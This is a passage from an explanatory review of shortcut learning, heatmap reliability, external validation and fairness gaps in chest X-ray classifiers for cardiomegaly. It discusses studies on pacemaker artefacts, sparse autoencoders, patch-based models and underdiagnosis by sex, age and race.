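Fel and colleagues observed this kind of escape with their bird photographs. When they penalised a fixed direction for the background, the network began to encode the background along a new one. Recomputing the direction every 100 training steps let the penalty follow it. Reveal2Revise is also meant to be repeated, so a natural next step for the transformer would be another round with a new CAV.

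These correction figures are all for brightness, and a pacemaker would probably be harder to remove. Pahde and colleagues brightened images regardless of what the heart looked like, but patients with pacemakers tend to have larger hearts. A pacemaker CAV could therefore include some of the network's evidence for an enlarged heart, which would be suppressed along with the pacemaker. One precaution is to compute the CAV from images with and without pacemakers, with the same proportion of enlarged hearts in each group. Fel and colleagues similarly balanced pneumothorax between images with and without a chest drain.

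When an artefact has a definite location, developers can also mask it and penalise the network for responding to the pixels inside the mask. Pahde and colleagues did not use this method on brightness, which affects the whole image. The method could work for the metal box of a pacemaker, but the wires cross the heart, so masking them would also penalise the network for responding to parts of the heart.

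A pacemaker correction is also harder to test, because brightening every test image is easy but adding or removing a pacemaker requires an editor such as FastDiME. Researchers could combine the two approaches by using the CAV to change the network and edited images to check whether its predictions still depend on the pacemaker.

### Sparse autoencoders

Fitting a CAV takes some labelled examples of the artefact. A sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates without any. It is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a long list of features:

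a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and nearly all of the c values are zero for any one image. Since only a few features can be active at once, each tends to represent something recognisable, such as a wire.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to large networks trained on medical images. The reconstructed activations captured up to 94.1% of the variation in the originals, and ten features recovered 87.8% of the networks' performance on further tasks. A person can inspect ten features but would miss any shortcut in the others.

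Fel and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find and correct shortcuts in pneumothorax classification on CheXpert. The autoencoder reconstructed RAD-DINO's activations from 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without a pneumothorax. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each feature and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a spurious cue. In the version that looked for any kind of spurious cue, 38 features scored at least 8. These features marked chest drains, electrode leads, lettering and image borders.

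The researchers used these features to sort images into two groups, those likely to contain the cues and those unlikely to. They computed a set of directions from the differences between the groups and trained the classifier's final layer with penalties on those directions. One of the penalties has the same form as RR-ClArC's.

In the 1,152 training images, every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did. Fel and colleagues measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, and reported the lowest, which was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result without using drain labels to find the directions.

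Each combination had only 25 test patients, so a score of 56% has a margin of error of about 19 points. The method also still needed some drain labels, because the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, and they had to know which patients had a drain to calculate it.

Fel and colleagues did not test cardiomegaly. A similar search would probably find pacemaker wires and the letters "AP" easily, since both are compact and easy to describe. The AP view affects the whole image, so its effect might be harder to isolate and name.

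### Classifiers designed to show their evidence

Some researchers build the explanation into the classifier from the start. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, train a generator to make a radiograph look free of a finding:

edited image = x + M(x).

For cardiomegaly, the map M(x) contains the changes that would make an enlarged heart look normal. A second network learns to distinguish the edited images from real radiographs without cardiomegaly, which forces the generator to make realistic edits. The training loss also penalises large maps, twice as heavily when cardiomegaly is absent. The map is therefore fainter for a normal heart than for an enlarged one. A logistic regression classifies the image using only a reduced copy of the map.

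The model also learns a class centre for each finding, which is an average map of what it uses to identify that finding across all patients. To test whether class centres could expose a shortcut, Sun and colleagues inserted the text marker "CXR-ROOM1" into CheXpert images with cardiomegaly. The marker was visible in the class centre for cardiomegaly, so a developer could spot the problem without checking individual predictions. Sun and colleagues then used a limited number of hand-marked findings to train the model to keep its maps within the relevant area, which made it rely less on the marker.

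An inserted marker is easy to see in an average map because it looks the same in every image. Pacemakers vary in shape and position, so they would leave a blurrier trace. The generator is also a deep network that processes the whole radiograph. In principle, it could draw a stronger map over the heart because it had detected a pacemaker elsewhere, and that map would look like sound evidence of an enlarged heart.

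*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by cutting each image into 64 square patches. The same network scores each patch separately, so a pacemaker below the collarbone cannot affect the score of a patch over the lower heart. The average of the 64 scores decides the result. Wienholt and colleagues trained the model on CheXpert with VisualCheXbert's labels. Its mean AUROC across ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network given the whole image.

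This works for cardiomegaly, which is surprising because no patch can compare the heart's width with the chest's. If the image covers 43 cm, a patch is about 5 cm wide, too small to contain both edges of the heart. Averaging may compensate, because a larger heart fills more patches and could raise the total. But the model may also have relied partly on local cues such as wires, a possibility Wienholt and colleagues did not test.

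### How well heatmaps match radiologists

Most classifiers have no built-in explanation, so developers add a heatmap afterwards. A common method is Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map from a late layer of the network by its effect on the score for the finding, then adds the weighted maps together.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on CheXpert's test images. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group marked the point that best represented it. The hit rate is how often that point, or the hottest point of a method's heatmap, falls inside the outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The comparison was lenient because it counted only images in which the network had correctly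 detected the finding.

Wienholt and colleagues report hit rates for cardiomegaly on the same images. They give each patch a raw score and a scaled score, which is the raw score multiplied by the overall probability of the finding.

| Source of the point | Hit rate, cardiomegaly |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | 0.972 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled patch scores | 0.464 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 |
| MedicalPatchNet, raw patch scores | 0.269 |
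| Grad-CAM++ | 0.246 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.217 |

By contrast, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* reports a hit rate of 0.964 for cardiomegaly with Grad-CAM on ChestX-ray14. The network was different, and the target was a rectangle around the heart, which is easier to hit than a traced outline. Hit rates evidently depend heavily on how the test is set up.

A low hit rate does not necessarily mean bad reasoning either. Wienholt and colleagues note that radiologists mark the whole heart, while heatmaps tend to highlight the edges that help the network decide. A classifier that properly compared the heart with the chest would also need the inner edges of the ribs, and a highlighted point there would count as a miss.

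A high hit rate can be equally misleading. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a fracture classifier that relies entirely on an "R" or "L" in the corner of the image. A heatmap that correctly highlighted the letter would never score a hit, while one that highlighted bones at random would sometimes land on a fracture and so get a higher hit rate, despite misrepresenting what the classifier relies on.

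### Whether heatmaps help or mislead

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* tests whether a heatmap shown beside a prediction can serve as a check on that prediction, as a doctor may assume. For each positive prediction, the researchers divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 96% of the heat, the ratio is 1.6. A low ratio should indicate that the network has used something outside the chest.

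On CheXpert, this ratio separated correct from incorrect positive predictions no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.487 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.536 for a vision transformer. The networks' confidence did somewhat better, at 0.61 to 0.69 across three hospital collections. Adding the ratio to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than 0.011. The CheXpert figures pool eight findings, but the ratio would be a poor safeguard against pacemakers in particular, because the device and its wires lie mostly within the area counted as chest.

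For networks like DenseNet-121, there is also a mathematical reason not to treat a heatmap as a second opinion. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, its map adds up to

number of map positions × (score − a constant).

The heat map therefore distributes the score behind the prediction over the image. When a network wrongly gives cardiomegaly a high score, the map will still show strong highlighting, which may well be over the heart.

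Critics go further, arguing that heatmaps do harm by giving false reassurance. The same study cites a randomised trial in which showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model. The study itself did not test how radiologists use heatmaps, but its results support the critics' argument when a doctor has to judge a single patient's result.

The objection matters less to developers, who can use a heatmap to form a hypothesis and then test it. In one radiograph that a network had wrongly classified as showing a pneumothorax, all four methods that Wienholt and colleagues compared highlighted a chest tube. A developer could then edit out the tube and measure how far the score fell. A heatmap is much less informative when there is no visible artefact, because a change in brightness affects the whole image and leaves no particular spot to highlight.

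## Performance at other hospitals, across patient groups and in clinical products

A shortcut that raises a classifier's score at Stanford may be useless at a hospital with different machines and patients. Researchers look for such shortcuts with external tests, which use images from a hospital that supplied no training data. However, a shortcut is only one of several possible causes of a lower score on these tests.

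### Training at one hospital and testing at another

In *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019) trained a DenseNet-121 on each of four public collections and tested every version on all four. They used only frontal images and counted uncertain labels as negative. The table shows the AUROCs for cardiomegaly, with one row for each training collection.

| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
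|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.869 | 0.765 | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.832 | 0.827 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.910 | 0.882 |
| PadChest | 0.740 | 0.690 | 0.812 | 0.908 |

On each of the other three collections, the CheXpert network scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than the network trained on that collection. This comparison is fairer than comparing the CheXpert network's own scores across collections, because some test sets are harder than others. Its score hardly changed on ChestX-ray14 or PadChest and fell by about 0.10 on MIMIC-CXR, but even the network trained on MIMIC-CXR scored only 0.813 there, lower than on any of the other three collections.

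These gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even on the ChestX-ray14 test set, which has the fewest enlarged hearts (582), the margin of error is below 0.02. The networks trained on ChestX-ray14 and PadChest did worst on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, perhaps partly because their training images included only 1,950 and 3,283 enlarged hearts, compared with 15,885 in the CheXpert training images.

### Patients, equipment and labelling rules

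In the datasets used in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the share of images labelled positive for cardiomegaly ranges from 2.5% in ChestX-ray14 to 22.6% in VinDr-CXR, which comes from Vietnam. Prevalence alone does not change the AUROC, but the mix of cases does, because a very large heart is easier to rank correctly than a borderline one. The hospital behind ChestX-ray14 admits patients for research into particular illnesses, so its mix of cases is unusual.

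Equipment affects how an image looks. Pooch and colleagues compared pixel brightness and found similar distributions in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but different ones in the other two collections. Yet the network trained on CheXpert had its lowest cardiomegaly score on MIMIC-CXR, so brightness is unlikely to be the main cause of that drop.

Testing models on photographs of radiographs isolates the effect of image changes more cleanly, because the patients stay the same. *CheXternal* (2021) tested eight models from the CheXpert competition on smartphone photographs of radiographs, and all eight did significantly worse than on the originals. Three also did significantly worse than radiologists on the photographs. On radiographs from another institution, none did significantly worse than radiologists and five did significantly better. These results combine several findings, so results for cardiomegaly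 alone may differ.

Labelling rules can lower a classifier's score even if the patients and X-ray machines are identical. Suppose 30% of patients at two hospitals have enlarged hearts, and a classifier ranks every enlarged heart above every normal one. Radiologists omit a third of the enlarged hearts from their reports at the first hospital and two-thirds at the second, in both cases at random. The omitted hearts are labelled negative, and they make up 12.5% of the negative labels at the first hospital and 22% at the second. The classifier can only guess which enlarged hearts the reports mention, so its measured AUROC is 0.94 at the first hospital and 0.89 at the second. That difference is as large as the losses in the four-collection experiment.

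Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that labels are the main problem. Their networks transferred well for cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion but erratically for several other findings. They reason that if differences between images were to blame, performance would have suffered on most findings. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a change of scanner could easily hide a small nodule and leave a large heart obvious.

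Cohen and colleagues also checked whether networks trained on data from different hospitals agreed on the same patients. For cardiomegaly they mostly did, but the network trained on ChestX-ray14 often disagreed with the others despite good AUROCs. The choice between two classifiers with similar AUROCs can therefore affect which patients are referred for an echocardiogram.

Pooch and colleagues suggest that a hospital fine-tune the network on a small set of images from its own machines. Cohen and colleagues object that this mostly teaches the network local labelling habits, which raises its score without improving its readings. For cardiomegaly, a hospital could address this objection by fine-tuning on echocardiogram results instead of its own reports.

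### Training on marked hearts

Another approach is to show the network where the finding is. For *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), Luo, Chen and colleagues collected 34,501 radiographs on which radiologists had drawn boxes around any of nine findings. They trained one network, CheXNet, on yes-or-no labels for the whole image, and another, CheXDet, on the boxes. They also trained a version of CheXNet with 179,919 extra images from CheXpert.

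| Test | CheXNet | CheXNet with CheXpert images | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, AUROC on PadChest | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Fracture, AUROC on PadChest | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Nodule, AUROC on PadChest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Locating enlarged hearts on ChestX-ray14 (maximum 1) | 0.08 | – | 0.79 |

The boxes made a large difference for fractures and nodules, which are small and can be almost anywhere. They made no difference for cardiomegaly, perhaps because the heart is always in the same place and a network can find it without help. The CheXpert images raised the cardiomegaly score slightly and made the nodule score much worse.

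CheXNet's location score of 0.08 for cardiomegaly doesn't show that it relied on something other than the signs of disease, although Luo and colleagues interpret such results that way. They drew boxes around the hottest 40% of CheXNet's heatmap and counted a hit only if the overlap with the radiologists' box was more than half of the total area covered by the two. In their examples, the heatmap covered only the left side of the heart. A box around exactly the left half would have an overlap of one-half and count as a miss, even though the left edge is useful evidence of enlargement.

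The networks also made many of the same mistakes. CheXDet missed 12 enlarged hearts in the internal test, and CheXNet missed 8 of those 12. CheXNet also raised 154 of CheXDet's 222 false alarms. CheXDet had a different design and received larger images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

### One threshold and unequal miss rates

A classifier can perform as well overall at a new hospital and still work poorly for one group of patients there. Researchers usually compare groups by miss rate, the share of patients with the finding whom the classifier does not flag. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if all groups have the same miss rate and the same false-alarm rate. Calibration of its scores within every group is a separate condition.

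These two conditions can conflict. In the invented example below, a classifier gives only two scores, 0.10 and 0.60, and each is calibrated in both younger and older patients. A clinic flags everyone who scores at least 0.2.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.10 | 900, of whom 90 have enlarged hearts | 500, of whom 50 have enlarged hearts |
| Score of 0.60 | 100, of whom 60 have enlarged hearts | 500, of whom 300 have enlarged hearts |
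| Missed enlarged hearts | 90 of 150 (60%) | 50 of 350 (14%) |
| False alarms | 40 of 850 (5%) | 200 of 650 (31%) |

The classifier misses 60% of enlarged hearts in younger patients and 14% in older ones, even though a given score corresponds to the same probability of an enlarged heart in both groups. Enlarged hearts are rarer in younger patients, so a larger share of them receive low scores. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 for younger patients would catch every case, but it would also flag all 1,000 younger patients.

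### Underdiagnosis by sex, age, race and insurance

*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measured gaps in sensitivity between patient groups for networks trained on three public collections. On ChestX-ray14, sensitivity for cardiomegaly differed by 39 percentage points between men and women, the widest gap by sex of any finding. The test images probably included only about 280 enlarged hearts, but the margin of error is still roughly 12 points, well below the gap. On MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity for cardiomegaly differed by 44 points between the best and worst age groups, again the widest gap of any finding.

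Differences by sex were smaller in CheXpert. The widest gap was 14 points, for consolidation, so the gap for cardiomegaly was at most 14 points. A network trained on all three collections together had the smallest gaps by age and sex, averaged over findings, though it covered fewer findings.

A follow-up study, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, measured how often classifiers wrongly declare patients healthy. Its underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with at least one abnormality for whom the classifier returns "no finding". The rate does not directly measure performance on cardiomegaly, because an enlarged heart is only one of the abnormalities counted.

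On CheXpert, the rate was higher for women than for men, and highest among patients aged 20 to 40. CheXpert had no information on race or insurance at the time, so the results for those come from MIMIC-CXR, where Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid had higher rates. Patients in two such groups often fared even worse. On ChestX-ray14, men had a higher rate than women.

The groups with more missed illness had fewer false reports of illness. The researchers therefore concluded that the classifier was selectively underdiagnosing these groups rather than making more errors of every kind.

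Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) reply in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that differences in prevalence produce the same pattern when every group has the same threshold. The younger patients in the example above have more misses and fewer false alarms for this reason. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 have the label "no finding", compared with 15% of those under 40. Among Black women, the shares are 9% and 21%.

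Their other objection is that errors in the labels can make the test penalise the better classifier. If radiologists often left enlarged hearts out of young women's reports, a classifier that copied the omissions would look fair, while one that correctly flagged those hearts would seem to raise too many false alarms in young women.

Bernhardt and colleagues argue that this kind of test can't show whether the classifiers are fair. The remedy depends on the cause. If prevalence is responsible, developers can reweight the training data or adjust thresholds, but if the labels are wrong, they have to replace them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds for each group, because the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined, many groups are too small for a reliable threshold, and categories such as race have unclear boundaries.

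Yang and colleagues later tested whether differences in prevalence explained the gaps between groups by rebalancing a test set so that disease was equally common in every combination of age and race. The age gap for cardiomegaly shrank, but significant gaps remained across the findings they tested. Prevalence seems to explain part of the gaps, but rebalancing could not correct any wrong labels. Some groups may also be harder to judge, such as older women, whose cardiothoracic ratios are often close to the usual cut-off.

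### Recognising race from an image

Besides age and sex, networks can detect race. Gichoya and colleagues showed that they can recognise a patient's self-reported race from medical images, including images from other hospitals. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes an early version of that work, in which differences in tissue density and similar factors did not explain the result. Information about race was present in every region of the image and remained detectable when the researchers degraded the image until experts could no longer tell that it was medical. Cropping out a corner or masking a device would therefore not remove it.

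Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found similar information in the vision-language model CheXzero. A simple classifier using the model's internal features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 on 480 MIMIC-CXR images. Three radiologists did only slightly better than chance at recognising race from the same images.

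The 2025 study also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on CheXpert's test set. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, the parent label of cardiomegaly, the model had an AUROC of 0.917, but its miss rates differed more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, greatly overstate the certainty of these differences. About 5% of CheXpert's images show Black patients. If the 500 test patients have a similar makeup, about 27 are Black and 14 of those have an enlarged cardiomediastinum, so one extra miss would change the group's miss rate by 7 percentage points. The p-values are probably so small because the researchers compared 1,000 random resamples of the same patients as though each were new evidence.

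### Testing whether a classifier uses race

A network whose features contain information about race does not necessarily use it to predict cardiomegaly. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network does so in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* by varying how much of this information the features contained. They added a second output that predicts race from the same features used to predict cardiomegaly. During training, they multiplied this output's influence on the layers that compute those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features more informative about race, and a negative factor makes them less informative.

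They trained five networks with each of 25 factors. They froze each network, measured how well its features predicted race, and compared this with the difference in error rates between Black and white patients. If the difference is larger in networks whose features predict race better, the networks are probably using race as a shortcut.

On CheXpert, networks with more information about race tended to have larger differences in cardiomegaly error rates between groups (rank correlation 0.47). Some networks with less of this information had smaller differences and predicted cardiomegaly just as well, so removing race as a shortcut doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. But the error rates depend on labels from radiology reports. If radiologists mention enlarged hearts more often in one group than another, part of the difference in error rates may come from the reports.

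The same method gave a different result for acne in skin photographs. The classifier missed acne more often in older patients, and its features contained a lot of information about age. But varying the amount of that information did not consistently change the gap in miss rates, so an unequal miss rate does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut.

### Whether corrections survive a change of hospital

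Yang and colleagues (2024) examined whether a classifier made fair at one hospital remains fair at another. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using six training methods and four tasks, including cardiomegaly classification. With ordinary training, miss rates for cardiomegaly differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Networks whose features revealed more about age tended to have wider gaps, with a correlation of 0.81.

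Two kinds of correction closed the age gap on MIMIC-CXR with little loss of AUROC. One gives the group with the worst results more weight in training, and the other trains the network not to encode the patient's group, much as Brown and colleagues did with a negative factor.

The researchers also tested the networks on images from five other collections, including CheXpert. Networks with high AUROCs on MIMIC-CXR generally had high AUROCs on the other collections, but fairness on MIMIC-CXR predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient characteristic they examined, networks with the smallest fairness gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. For cardiomegaly and race, the networks that best balanced accuracy and fairness on MIMIC-CXR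 often did not do so on the new images.

A change of hospital can affect groups differently. A network trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate on CheXpert images. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that a hospital could not have predicted from the CheXpert results.

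Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a network without images from the new hospital. Choosing the network whose features contained the least information about a patient's group led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps there than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data. For "no finding", networks with more equal error rates across groups tended to have less equal calibration, the same conflict as in the two-score example.

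### From a benchmark score to a clinical product

By late 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 691 medical devices that use AI, most of them for radiology, according to *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review. A cleared product may not have passed a test at an outside hospital. Yang and colleagues point out that the FDA does not require external validation and relies on the developer's own assessment.

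The developer of a product that reports cardiomegaly must choose a threshold or a cut-off for the cardiothoracic ratio, decide whether to accept AP views, and specify which patients the product is for. A CheXpert AUROC is not enough to make these choices. A hospital also needs to know whether the developer measured accuracy against radiologists' opinions or echocardiograms.

The systematic review found that sensitivity stayed above 85% in most external tests of radiology AI, but specificity fell by as much as 24%. Among 1,000 patients, 120 of whom have enlarged hearts, the classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would raise 176 false alarms, and 35% of its alarms would be correct. If its specificity fell by 24 percentage points at a new hospital, it would raise 387 false alarms, and only 20% of its alarms would be correct. The review covers many kinds of scan and disease, so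 the drop for cardiomegaly could be different.

The external tests and fairness studies above are all retrospective. Researchers ran models on stored images, and no patient's care depended on the result. In a prospective study, a hospital would fix the product's threshold in advance and run the product on patients as they arrived. The hospital would then count how many people with enlarged hearts got an echocardiogram they would otherwise have missed, and how many others got one unnecessarily.

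To measure sensitivity properly, the hospital would also have to give echocardiograms to patients the product had cleared. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 patients with enlarged hearts. If 12% of patients have an enlarged heart, the hospital would need roughly 2,050 echocardiograms to find that many. CheXpert's test set has 151 enlarged hearts, all identified from the radiograph alone.
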